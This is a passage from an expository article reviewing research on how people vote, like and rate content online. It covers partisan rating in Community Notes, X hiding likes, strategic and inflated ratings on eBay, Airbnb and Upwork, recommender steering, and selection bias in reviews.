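Stronger agreement clearly predicted upvoting. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement was associated with a rise of almost half a point in participants' rated likelihood of upvoting, on a seven-point scale. The evidence that people also follow the group is weaker. On average, participants rated their likelihood of upvoting 0.70 points higher for views they thought were in the majority (5.63) than for views they thought were in the minority (4.93). After a statistical model accounted for strength of agreement and for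 differences between participants and subreddits, the gap fell to 0.22 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Much of the original gap may therefore reflect who holds unpopular views and how strongly they hold them.

Participants were much more cautious about commenting than about upvoting. Their average likelihood of posting a view was 4.15 if they thought it was in the majority and 3.01 if they thought it was in the minority, and a gap of 0.76 remained in the corresponding model. They were likely to upvote about half of the minority views they were unwilling to post. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people upvote more freely because upvotes are anonymous and so carry less risk of disapproval. The extra effort of commenting would not by itself explain why people held back unpopular views in particular.

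Participants were responding to hypothetical comments, and the researchers had not planned the upvoting analysis in advance. Still, people appear willing to upvote views they share even when the vote is anonymous, which fits the idea that people can vote to express something to themselves.

People may upvote comments that favour their side out of agreement rather than loyalty. Those who think a view is correct will tend to think a comment defending it is better than one attacking it, and may upvote it as an honest judgement of quality. To find out whether loyalty overrides judgement, researchers would need to show people the same comment and vary which side its author belongs to. They could also ask people to rate each comment's quality separately and compare those ratings with their upvotes.

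### Partisan ratings in Community Notes

Raters in Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, have a more specific task than voters on Reddit. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied Community Notes in 2022, when it was still called Birdwatch. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), they found that contributors were more likely to rate notes by members of the opposing party as unhelpful and tended to write notes about opponents' posts.

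Contributors with partisan motives were often right, however. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one agreed with the contributors on 86% of them. Martel described partisanship as "a good incentive" for people to check facts. Counting agreement from just one fact-checker is a lenient standard, though, and the sample leaves out misleading tweets that contributors failed to flag, perhaps because they came from their own side. Still, partisanship may have more effect on which posts people scrutinise than on whether they judge them correctly.

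Chuai and colleagues examined what happens to ratings after X displays a note, using data on 437,396 notes and about 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 notes, and 30.2% of these later lost their helpful status and disappeared. The researchers classified raters by how closely their past ratings matched those of the note's writer. In the four hours before and after display, 26.5% of ratings came from people with similar rating histories, 7.9% from people with dissimilar ones, and the rest from people in between.

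They then subtracted the number of unhelpful ratings from the number of helpful ones in each 15-minute interval. Immediately after a note was displayed, this balance rose by 0.148 among similar raters and by 0.139 among those in between, but fell by 0.032 among dissimilar raters. The divergence was larger for notes that later disappeared. For those, the balance rose by 0.298 among similar raters and fell by 0.083 among dissimilar ones.

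The dissimilar raters were few but influential, because X requires agreement across viewpoints. When the researchers recalculated the notes' helpfulness scores without this group's ratings, the scores of disappeared notes rose the most. Dissimilar raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. Chuai and colleagues conclude that ideological or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does.

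The results are less clear on whether display made individual raters more partisan. Display also increased the number of ratings by about 39%, and because the balance is the number of helpful ratings minus the number of unhelpful ones, it can change when more people rate even if opinion stays the same. If a group gives four helpful and six unhelpful ratings in one interval, then eight and twelve in the next, its balance falls from −2 to −4, although 60% of its ratings are unhelpful in both. The people who rate a note after display may also differ from those who rated it before. Because the researchers inferred viewpoints from past ratings, "dissimilar" raters may differ from the writer in their standards for a good note as well as in their politics.

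It is also unclear how much of this rating is expressive. The displayed notes had averaged about 183 ratings each, so p is much larger than on a post with thousands of votes, and a small group can remove a note. A contributor who rates an opponent's note as unhelpful may enjoy taking a side, think the note is poor, or want it to disappear. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

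### What happened when X hid likes

If people like posts to show others where they stand, it should matter whether others can see their likes. On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing the public which posts each user had liked. X said the change was meant "to better protect your privacy" (Associated Press, 2024). Authors could still see who had liked their posts.

X had argued that when likes were public, many people "feel discouraged from liking content that might be 'edgy'" because they feared retaliation or wanted to protect their image, according to Social Champ's *X Hides Post Likes for All Users*. If so, likes on risky posts should rise once they are private. But the theory of expressive voting gives a reason to expect likes on political posts to fall, since people who like them to display their loyalty lose most of their audience. If both effects occurred, they could partly cancel out.

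Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report the study of this change mentioned earlier in *When "Likers" Go Private*. They collected 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. They classed 807 of the accounts as a high reputational risk to anyone who liked their posts: 566 politicians, 144 people who sell content on the subscription site OnlyFans, 66 political influencers, and 31 people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists. The low-risk accounts belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

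The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. For example, if likes rose by 2% on low-risk posts and 7% on high-risk posts, the estimated effect would be about 5%. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change. As a second test, they compared likes with reposts on the high-risk accounts, because the change did not affect reposts.

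Likes on high-risk posts did not detectably rise relative to either low-risk posts or reposts. They rose by an estimated 1.0% relative to low-risk posts (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.3%) and fell by an estimated 1.0% relative to reposts (−2.5% to 0.5%). In the comparison with low-risk posts, likes rose for some categories, including by 6.3% for extremists and 12.5% for left-leaning political influencers. But they also rose by 12.5% for actors, a low-risk category, and no category had a significant rise relative to reposts, so these increases probably had other causes.

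The results count against a large effect, but they don't show that there was no effect, because the confidence interval for the main comparison includes a rise of about 4%. The paper therefore goes too far in calling the result a true null effect on the grounds that the weekly estimates fell within 1% of zero.

The researchers also surveyed 203 X users in the United States, asking how likely they would be to like posts on various topics if their likes were public and if their likes were private. On a scale from 0 to 100, privacy raised the average likelihood by 3.3 to 5.1 points for risky topics such as abortion, immigration and gun control. It made no significant difference for art or for charities working to end hunger, but it raised the average for pop culture by 3.7 points.

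Even when likes were private, participants were less willing to like posts on risky topics. With public likes, they rated their likelihood of liking a post at 35.5 for abortion and 57.6 for art, a gap of 22 points. With private likes, the gap was still 18 points. If these answers are accurate, most of people's reluctance to like posts about abortion has little to do with the public seeing their likes. They may disagree with many of the posts, find the topic unpleasant, or not want the post's author to see their name.

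Several explanations could account for the lack of a rise on X. One is that identity matters in private too. People who like a politician's posts out of support can keep doing so for their own satisfaction, and the politician can still see the like. Another is that many of the accounts classed as high-risk were not very risky to like for the people most likely to see their posts. Most belonged to politicians, and someone who follows a senator they voted for may never have minded others knowing.

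This explanation works less well for OnlyFans accounts, where the study also found no significant rise in likes. Few people would have liked those posts to show loyalty, and many would presumably prefer not to be seen liking them, so hiding likes should have had a clear effect. The most worried users may already have been using a second account or paying to hide their likes. Gizmodo's *Likes on X Are Officially None of My Business* notes that Premium subscribers previously had that option.

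Another explanation is that people don't always do what they say they would. Chuai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people act on their intentions about half the time. Many users also didn't know about the change, since 46.5% of the survey's participants first learned of it from the survey. The researchers still found no effect four months after the change, but some users may not have known about it even then.

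Together these two factors could reconcile the survey with the data from X. If the survey scale is read as a probability, privacy raised the chance of liking a post on a risky topic by roughly a tenth, for example from 35.5% to 40.3% for abortion and from 41.9% to 45.5% for gun control. If only half of users knew about the change, and they acted on half of their increased willingness, likes would rise by about 2.5%, which is within the study's margin of error. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the study could have missed a small effect of the audience.

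The third explanation is that a small number of heavy users and automated accounts give a large share of likes. Automated accounts have no reputation to protect, and people who like hundreds of political posts a week are unlikely to be shy about their politics. Ordinary users could then become bolder without much effect on the totals. For example, if they gave 20% of the likes on a politician's posts before the change and 10% more likes after it, the total would rise by only 2%, assuming everyone else behaved as before.

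A field experiment on social advertising also suggests that an audience affects likes. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, found that displaying likes had a different effect on whether users liked an advertisement than on whether they clicked on it. Chuai and colleagues cite this as evidence that social pressure influences public likes more than it influences less visible actions such as clicking. Chuai and colleagues could see only how many likes each post received, not who gave them, so they could not tell whether hiding likes made ordinary users of X bolder. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the change.

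## Ratings chosen to change an outcome

An expressive vote can satisfy the voter even if it changes nothing. People choose a strategic vote for its effect on something, such as a film's average, a seller's behaviour, a freelancer's prospects or their own feed. The rating that best achieves that effect may not match their opinion.

### Moving an average

Suppose a film averages 4.2 stars from nine ratings, and a tenth viewer thinks it deserves 3. If n people have already rated the film and their average is A, a new rating r produces

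new average = (n × A + r) / (n + 1)

If nine ratings average 4.2, adding an honest 3 lowers the average to 4.08, while adding a strategic 1 lowers it to 3.88. Neither brings the average down to 3, but the one-star rating lowers it more than twice as much.

A viewer who wants the average to equal some target t should choose the available rating closest to

r = (n + 1) × t − n × A

For a target of 3, r = −7.8, so the viewer gives the minimum, 1. Even people who barely disagree with the average have a reason to exaggerate. A viewer who thinks the film deserves 4.1 gets r = 3.2 and should give 3 stars, although 4 is closer to their opinion.

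With 1,000 ratings, the same viewer's formula gives a large negative number, so they too should give 1 star, but doing so now gains them almost nothing. For the viewer who thinks the film deserves 3, an honest rating gives an average of 4.199 and a strategic 1 gives 4.197. A site that displays one decimal place shows 4.2 either way.

Exaggerating a rating is mainly worthwhile when a film has few ratings, or when its average is close to a threshold, such as the cut-off for a list of films with four stars or more. The viewer must also care what strangers see, and must not lose much by misreporting. If the site uses ratings to recommend films, a viewer who gives a false 1 may not be shown some films they would have enjoyed.

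If viewers on both sides exaggerate, most ratings will be 1 or 5, and the average will mostly reflect how many people wanted to raise or lower it. Extreme ratings don't prove that people exaggerated, since those with strong opinions may just be more eager to rate. The temptation to exaggerate also depends on how the site calculates the score. If it displayed the median, the middle rating when all are put in order, a 1 and a 3 would usually have the same effect on a film whose median was 4.

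### Voting as a group

A large number of ratings protects an average against one person, but not against an organised group. If a film has 1,000 ratings averaging 4.2, another 67 people giving it one star will bring the average below 4. Comment scores are easier to move, and eleven visitors can push a comment with 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes below zero. In vote brigading, members of one forum go to another to vote together. Review bombing is a sudden wave of low ratings, usually in protest at something the product's maker has done.

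In May 2024, Sony announced that PC players of the game *Helldivers 2* would have to link it to a PlayStation Network account. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews on the game store Steam within days, and Sony dropped the requirement. The reviews are a clear example of strategic voting because players meant them to change Sony's decision.

The score was a misleading measure of how well the game played, but the reviews contained a relevant warning for buyers in the many countries where PlayStation Network was unavailable. A site that deletes a review bomb may delete useful information along with the protest.

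Businesses also have a motive to manipulate ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes research by Luca and Zervas on restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious or fake. Such reviews had become more common, and restaurants used fake reviews to improve their own reputations and to harm competitors. Fans may do something similar without being paid. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) mentions spam-like activity to promote a favourite musician, and excessive ratings meant to make a system recommend an item to others.

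One defence is to accept ratings only from customers. The online labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied also weights each rating by the value of the job, which makes fake ratings expensive. But restricting ratings to customers does little against a protest by real customers. Steam accepts reviews only from people who have the game in their accounts, and the *Helldivers 2* players who protested had it in theirs.

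### Reward and retaliation between buyers and sellers

On eBay, a buyer and a seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site published each rating immediately. A buyer who complained first gave the seller a chance to retaliate. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) looked for signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007.

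About 70% of traders left feedback. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to leave feedback, both would have done so in about 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Their ratings were also much more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared displeasure with a bad transaction wouldn't alone explain why the order mattered so much. Sellers who gave negative ratings also gave them faster when the buyer's rating had been negative (a median of 0.77 days) than when it had been positive (2.98 days).

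Retaliation was rare, accounting for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left feedback. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation did more damage, because dissatisfied buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. They cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Yet in one of their data sets, 67% of the eBay users had entirely positive records.

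Reciprocity also encouraged buyers to report sales that had gone well, because sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one. A redesign that removed every opportunity for reciprocity could therefore leave eBay with too few reports of good sales.

Bolton and colleagues tested two redesigns in a laboratory market with 192 students. One hid the buyer's and seller's ratings of each other until the feedback stage was over. The other kept these ratings open but let buyers add a second rating of the seller, which the seller could not see before responding. Sellers chose the quality they delivered, while buyers paid automatically, so sellers had no legitimate reason to rate buyers negatively.

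Under both redesigns, buyers rated mediocre quality more harshly, and scores became better predictors of quality. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about 80% under either redesign. But hiding the ratings reduced the share of sellers who left feedback from about 60% to 34%, and the share of buyers from about 80% to 68%. The extra buyer rating caused no significant drop.

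eBay introduced the second design in 2007. Buyers could now also rate sellers from 1 to 5 on matters such as the accuracy of the description and the speed of delivery, and sellers saw only averages. This produced unusually direct evidence of strategic rating, because the same buyer rated the same sale twice. Of the buyers whose new ratings averaged 1, the lowest possible, about 15% still gave the seller a positive rating in public. They had reason to be careful. Sellers retaliated against 46.8% of negative public ratings, but against only 0.4% of buyers who combined a positive public rating with the lowest anonymous one.

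Airbnb tested the other design, simultaneous publication, in a randomised experiment in May and June 2014. In the control group, hosts and guests could read the other side's review before writing their own. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid each review until both people had submitted one or a fixed period had passed.

*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests in the treatment group gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, and attributes the drop to less retaliation. But guests did not become more generous overall. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that the share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%, and that the share of guest reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Three- and four-star ratings became more common. Hiding the reviews seems to have prevented some spiteful low ratings and some overly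 polite high ones. Airbnb users also reviewed more often, apparently because they were curious to see what the other side had written, despite the worry that hiding ratings would discourage feedback.

These changes are small. If fear of retaliation were the main reason for Airbnb's high ratings, removing most opportunities to retaliate should have lowered the five-star share by much more than one percentage point. In *Platform Papers*, Fradkin reports that the researchers detected no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples (*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*). The laboratory market had shown larger benefits, but its buyers had little information besides the scores, while Airbnb guests can also look at photos, prices and written reviews.

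### Rating inflation

Publishing both sides' ratings at the same time protects raters from retaliation, but it does not stop them from worrying about the person they rate. The labour market in *Reputation Inflation*, which Holtz and Fradkin identify as Upwork, already did this. Even so, the average rating that employers gave freelancers rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%.

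Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved or because the site got better at matching them with employers. To separate these improvements from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with other measures of satisfaction. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written text, then applied it to later reviews. The text had become more positive, but much less than the stars had, and they estimate that inflation caused more than half of the rise over six years. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. If the written reviews had also become kinder than employers' opinions, true inflation would be higher than the estimate.

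The site also began asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. Almost no employers gave good feedback in private and a bad rating in public. While the site collected both kinds of rating, private ratings fell and public ratings of the same jobs rose.

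Filippas and colleagues explain this by employers' reluctance to give low ratings. A bad rating can lose a freelancer work, and the employer may feel guilty about that or expect an angry complaint. This reluctance explains why ratings are high, but for them to keep rising, giving the same rating has to become more harmful over time. A freelancer with 4 stars looks better than most when the average is 3.7, but may put off clients when it is 4.8. An employer who doesn't want to hurt the freelancer then has to give 5, which raises the average further and makes a 4 even more harmful.

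A policy change allowed the researchers to test this. After ten months, the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who had given which score. Employers still had little reason to fear retaliation, but their ratings now affected freelancers' prospects. The ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. The timing fits the idea that employers wanted to avoid harming freelancers. However, this was not a randomised experiment, and some of the rise could reflect better hiring once employers had more information.

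Rating inflation makes it harder to tell good freelancers from very good ones. Suppose one freelancer satisfies 99% of clients enough to earn 5 stars, and another satisfies 90%. After ten jobs, the first has about a 90% chance of a perfect record (0.99¹⁰), and the second has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). If clients used the whole scale, the two might look different much sooner. Inflation especially disadvantages newcomers to the site, who may not know that 4.5 stars is a poor score.

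Holtz and Fradkin suggest relying more on private feedback, or showing each rating relative to other users' ratings. Private feedback may have limits. In the labour market, private ratings were more candid while they had no consequences for freelancers, and became less so once the site used them to inform clients. Relative scores would make differences easier to see, but a considerate employer would still have a reason to give 5.

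The problem is probably smaller where raters have no personal contact with whoever they rate. Filippas and colleagues found that average ratings rose in four other marketplaces where individuals deal with each other, including a home-sharing site. They note that ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out.

### Teaching a recommender

People also use reactions to influence what they themselves will see, as X encouraged its users to do when it hid likes in 2024. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe such behaviour by comparing two kinds of user. A naive user reacts in whatever way is most enjoyable at the moment. A strategic user also considers later recommendations:

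value of a reaction = enjoyment now + expected value of its effect on later recommendations

Pressing "like" hardly changes how much someone enjoys a song, so even a small expected effect on recommendations can determine whether they press it. Skipping a song they enjoy to influence recommendations is a bigger sacrifice, because they miss the rest of the song.

To test whether people behave strategically, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest received no such information.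 The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations increased the number of likes and dislikes by 3.6. It also led people to skip more songs within five seconds, perhaps to rate more of them. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but this doesn't easily explain why those told about listening time used fewer likes, since their instructions did not mention likes.

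These results show that the number of reactions depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but not that people gave false reactions. The main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so a participant who honestly rated more songs would produce the same result as one who clicked "like" on songs they didn't enjoy. One result also fits the strategic explanation poorly. If people changed their behaviour to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to participants who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. Participants who did not expect recommendations may have used likes to help the researchers learn about musical taste.

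The survey after the experiment provides better evidence of misleading likes. One participant gave a Blink-182 song a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist. One person liked and disliked YouTube videos against their real opinions to be unpredictable.

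About 47% of the answers described strategic behaviour on the participants' own platforms. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember or exaggerate their own. Still, the survey and the experiment are hard to reconcile with the view in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". Many people seem to do it at least occasionally, though nobody has shown what share of likes they give for this reason.

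Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether users can steer TikTok's recommendations. They used automated accounts that first watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with identical histories to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Skipping videos on the topic led TikTok to show fewer of them, and marking them "Not interested" usually had a larger effect. But that option is in the share menu or behind a long press, so some users may never find it.

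When accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic and began watching videos about it again, the topic often took over their feeds again, especially if it was cooking or fitness. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and treat it as a limit on users' control. TikTok could reply that it was responding to renewed interest, since the accounts had started to watch those videos in full. The disagreement is over whether a person who watches has changed their mind or given in to a habit they wanted to break.

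Strategic reactions can be more informative than spontaneous ones. Someone who pauses to consider whether they want more of something may show their preferences more accurately than someone who watches a video to the end out of habit. Li and colleagues argue that platforms could capture users' intentions more accurately if they recognised deliberate uses of skipping and clicking. On this view, the listener who withholds a like to avoid hearing one artist all week gives the app accurate information about the feed they want, which a spontaneous like would have hidden.

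The argument is persuasive as long as the platform can tell what users mean by their actions. A user who thinks that only likes count may watch a video to the end and not like it, expecting to see fewer such videos, while the software treats the viewing time as interest. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform can also misread a test of a new algorithm. If likes increase after the change, users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be liking the better items they can find to steer the algorithm elsewhere. The platform can't tell which from the total number of likes.

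Even a rating that the platform interprets correctly may mislead other people. If a listener gives a thumbs-up to a mediocre song because they love the artist, the app may be right to play them more of that artist's songs. But if it also counts the thumbs-up in the song's public total, or uses it to recommend the song to listeners with similar tastes, other people will receive an endorsement that the listener never intended.

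## Who votes, and how much of the content they have seen

Most people who see a post do not react to it. If their opinions differ systematically from those of people who vote, selection bias makes the count an inaccurate measure of readers' opinions. Voters also differ in how much of the content they have seen, and some people look at it closely and then decide not to vote.

Suppose 100 people read an article, of whom 60 are satisfied with it and 40 are not. If 5% of the satisfied readers vote and 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the article gets 3 upvotes and 4 downvotes. Its approval rate is 3/7, or about 43%, although 60% of its readers were satisfied. Nobody in this example misreported their opinion or voted without reading. In general,

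displayed approval = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the share of readers who are satisfied, a is the chance that a satisfied reader votes, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied reader votes.

The number of readers does not appear in the formula, so a larger audience reduces only the random error. If 100,000 people read the article and vote at the same rates, it gets 3,000 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes, and its approval is still 43%. With seven votes, the figure is unreliable because one more upvote would raise it to 50%. With 7,000 votes, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the site appears to have strong evidence that most readers disliked the article, even though most of them liked it.

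Higher turnout doesn't make the approval figure more accurate if both groups' voting rates rise in proportion. If 10% of satisfied readers and 20% of dissatisfied readers vote, approval is again 43%. The figure improves if the two rates become closer in proportion. With rates of 30% and 40%, the article gets 18 upvotes and 16 downvotes, or 53% approval. When nearly everyone votes, the rates can't be very different, but when reactions are as rare as they are with chatbots, one group could easily be several times as likely to react as the other. A site that knew both rates could correct the error by giving more weight to votes from the group that votes less, but it normally has no record of what non-voters thought.

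A ranking can still be in the right order when this bias makes the percentages wrong. If dissatisfied readers were twice as likely as satisfied readers to vote on every article, articles that satisfied more readers would still show higher approval. The order can be wrong when this ratio varies between articles. An article that satisfies half its readers will show 50% approval if satisfied and dissatisfied readers are equally likely to vote. It can then rank above an article that satisfies more readers but whose dissatisfied readers are more likely to vote. Such variation seems likely, since an article about a controversial policy probably provokes its opponents more than a recipe provokes people who dislike the dish.

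### Why ratings pile up at the extremes

How strongly people feel also affects whether they vote. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. The typical product had many five-star ratings, few in the middle and a smaller peak at one star, so a chart of its ratings looks roughly like a J.

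Hu and colleagues attribute this shape to two kinds of selection, which they call purchasing bias and under-reporting bias. People mostly buy products they expect to like, which makes ratings more positive. Buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than those who want to "brag or moan", which leaves fewer ratings in the middle of the scale.

To find out what ratings would look like if everyone gave one, researchers asked 66 students to listen to a randomly selected CD and rate it, and 60 did. Their average rating was 3.12 stars, and fewer than 10% of them gave one or five stars. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its ratings were at the extremes.

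The experiment involved only one CD, and it removed both kinds of selection at once. The students had not chosen the CD, so many may have had mild opinions because they didn't care much about that sort of music. People who had paid for it might have had stronger opinions even if all of them had written reviews.

*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) separates the two better. In one experiment, some students reviewed the last restaurant they had visited, while others reviewed one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Ratings were more extreme when students could choose what to review, and the same was true of books. Purchasing bias can't explain the difference, because both groups reviewed restaurants they had visited and books they had read in the ordinary way.

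Schoenmueller and colleagues compared over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most platforms had many extreme ratings, but Netflix and the film site MovieLens had far fewer than Amazon. Extremes were less common on platforms where each person reviewed many things. People who review nearly everything have less opportunity to skip what they found mediocre. On Yelp, infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, while frequent reviewers of the same restaurants did so 36% of the time.

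Whether purchasing bias is an error depends on what a reader wants to know. Someone thinking of buying a heavy metal album probably wants the opinions of people who like heavy metal, and the buyers are a reasonable sample of them. The average rating is more misleading when a reader compares that album with one that people of all tastes have bought.

Under-reporting is harder to defend, and collecting more reviews does not remove it. Hu and colleagues show this with a model in which a product has quality q, and people's experiences of it vary around q with standard deviation σ. People buy the product only if it is worth the price to them, and review it only if their experience is above a high threshold or below a low one. As the number of reviews grows, the average rating approaches

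q + Λ × σ

where Λ depends on the price and the thresholds, among other things, but not on the number of reviews. The average equals q only for particular combinations of price and thresholds that happen to make Λ zero. In later work, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that shoppers realise that reviews are selective and try to allow for it by looking at more than the average, but correct for it only partly.

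### Missing ratings

Recommendation software has a similar problem, because it has to predict how people would rate things they haven't rated. Many methods assume these ratings are "missing at random". Roughly, this means that whether a rating is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s online radio service, on how often they rated songs depending on how they felt about them. Of these, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

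The users then rated ten songs chosen at random. They gave far fewer fours and fives than when they had chosen what to rate while listening to the radio. To check whether people had become harsher, Marlin and colleagues looked at about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both ways. The two ratings agreed well, so the difference came mainly from which songs people had rated.

Part of that difference comes from which songs people heard. LaunchCast users could influence what their station played, so they would have had fewer chances to rate music they disliked. The random ratings show how unrepresentative the ordinary ones were, but they can't separate the effect of users choosing which songs to rate from the effect of which songs they heard.

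### A small number of frequent raters

Some people vote far more often than others, so votes can overrepresent their opinions even if people of every opinion are equally likely to vote at least once. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people in X's fact-checking programme and found that the most active 20% of raters gave about 80% of them.

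Nudo and colleagues found that the most active raters were also the most polarised. Raters as a whole leaned slightly towards the Democrats, while the most active tenth leaned towards the Republicans. The researchers inferred these leanings from the ratings. For example, they counted rating a note as helpful when it called a Republican's post misleading as a sign of opposition to Republicans.

This measure combines what people choose to rate with how they rate it. Someone who rates only notes on Republicans' posts, and correctly rates most of them helpful, will look strongly anti-Republican. The most active raters returned repeatedly to the same accounts. The number of different authors whose posts they dealt with levelled off at around 430, compared with 970 in a simulation that shuffled the authors at random. Some of the apparent polarisation may therefore reflect whom people choose to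 scrutinise rather than unfair ratings.

The most frequent raters do affect the results. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published algorithm without the ratings of the ten most active people. Of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for public display, 4,587, or 3%, no longer did. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, who are less than 1% of all raters, had a much larger effect. Of the notes classed as unhelpful either before or after the removal, only 69% were in that class both times. The simulation doesn't show that the original decisions were wrong, since frequent raters may be better at the task. But a total of 184 million ratings makes the system seem to rely on more people's judgement than it does.

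### Voting without opening the post

Reddit's own data show how many votes a post has, but not what the voters did before voting. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 Reddit users who installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year. These users voted on 41,540 posts. For 73% of those posts, they voted without first opening the content or the comments.

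Participants varied widely in how often they opened a post or its comments before voting. Of those who voted, 31% did so for fewer than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so for at least four-fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to vote without opening posts. For about half of the participants, votes made up less than 1% of their recorded activity.

Glenski and colleagues conclude that votes probably depend heavily on the headline. If so, an upvote on a link to a long news report is weak evidence that the report is accurate or well written. A poor article with a misleading headline could get more upvotes than a good article with a dull one.

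Some of the votes in the 73% figure may still have been informed. A headline may contain the whole joke, or a small preview image may be enough to judge a photo. Some voters may already have read the article on the newspaper's own site or opened the post on their phones, which the extension did not track. An upvote can also mean "this is important news", and a reader can judge that from an accurate headline. The logs don't separate these cases from votes on articles that people needed to read before judging them.

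The figure also applies only to posts. Participants cast more than four times as many votes on comments, which Reddit normally displays in full beside the voting arrows. People may skim a comment before voting, but they can read it without opening anything. The participants were also volunteers. Glenski and colleagues point out that they observed behaviour rather than asking for opinions, so the usual worry about motivated respondents is less serious.

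*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed over 35 million public Facebook posts and found that people had not clicked on around 75% of the links they shared. This was more common for extreme political content and for content that matched the user's own politics. Since people share links they haven't read even under their own names, it is not surprising that they also cast anonymous votes without reading.

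Vote buttons may discourage reading. In an experiment reported in *Self-expression just a click away* (Sude, Pearson and Knobloch-Westerwick, 2021), people spent less time reading articles when they could like or dislike them. The researchers start from a theory that likes and votes make people feel like a source of information as well as an audience. If so, a reader who can vote may think more about what they want to express and less about what the article contains. Less reading doesn't always make a vote worse, since a few sentences may be enough to recognise a bad article. But adding vote buttons to collect readers' opinions may affect how well informed those opinions are.

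People tend to look much more closely at the top of a page. Glenski and colleagues found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, also found that likes and reposts depended strongly on position.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) explains that recommendation software decides whether, where and to whom to show an item based on its earlier estimate of the item's appeal. A high click rate may therefore partly reflect favourable placement. The paper contrasts click logs from such software with tests by the website Upworthy, which randomly assigned different headlines to the same article. A difference in clicks between two of those headlines reflects their wording, but does not show whether the article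 was worth reading.

### Looking without clicking

Someone who doesn't click may still have been interested. For *Why We Don't Click*, Ellison, Triệu and colleagues (2020) recruited 42 Facebook users from the staff of an American university. The participants browsed their own feeds for seven minutes while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The researchers then interviewed them, using the recording as a prompt.

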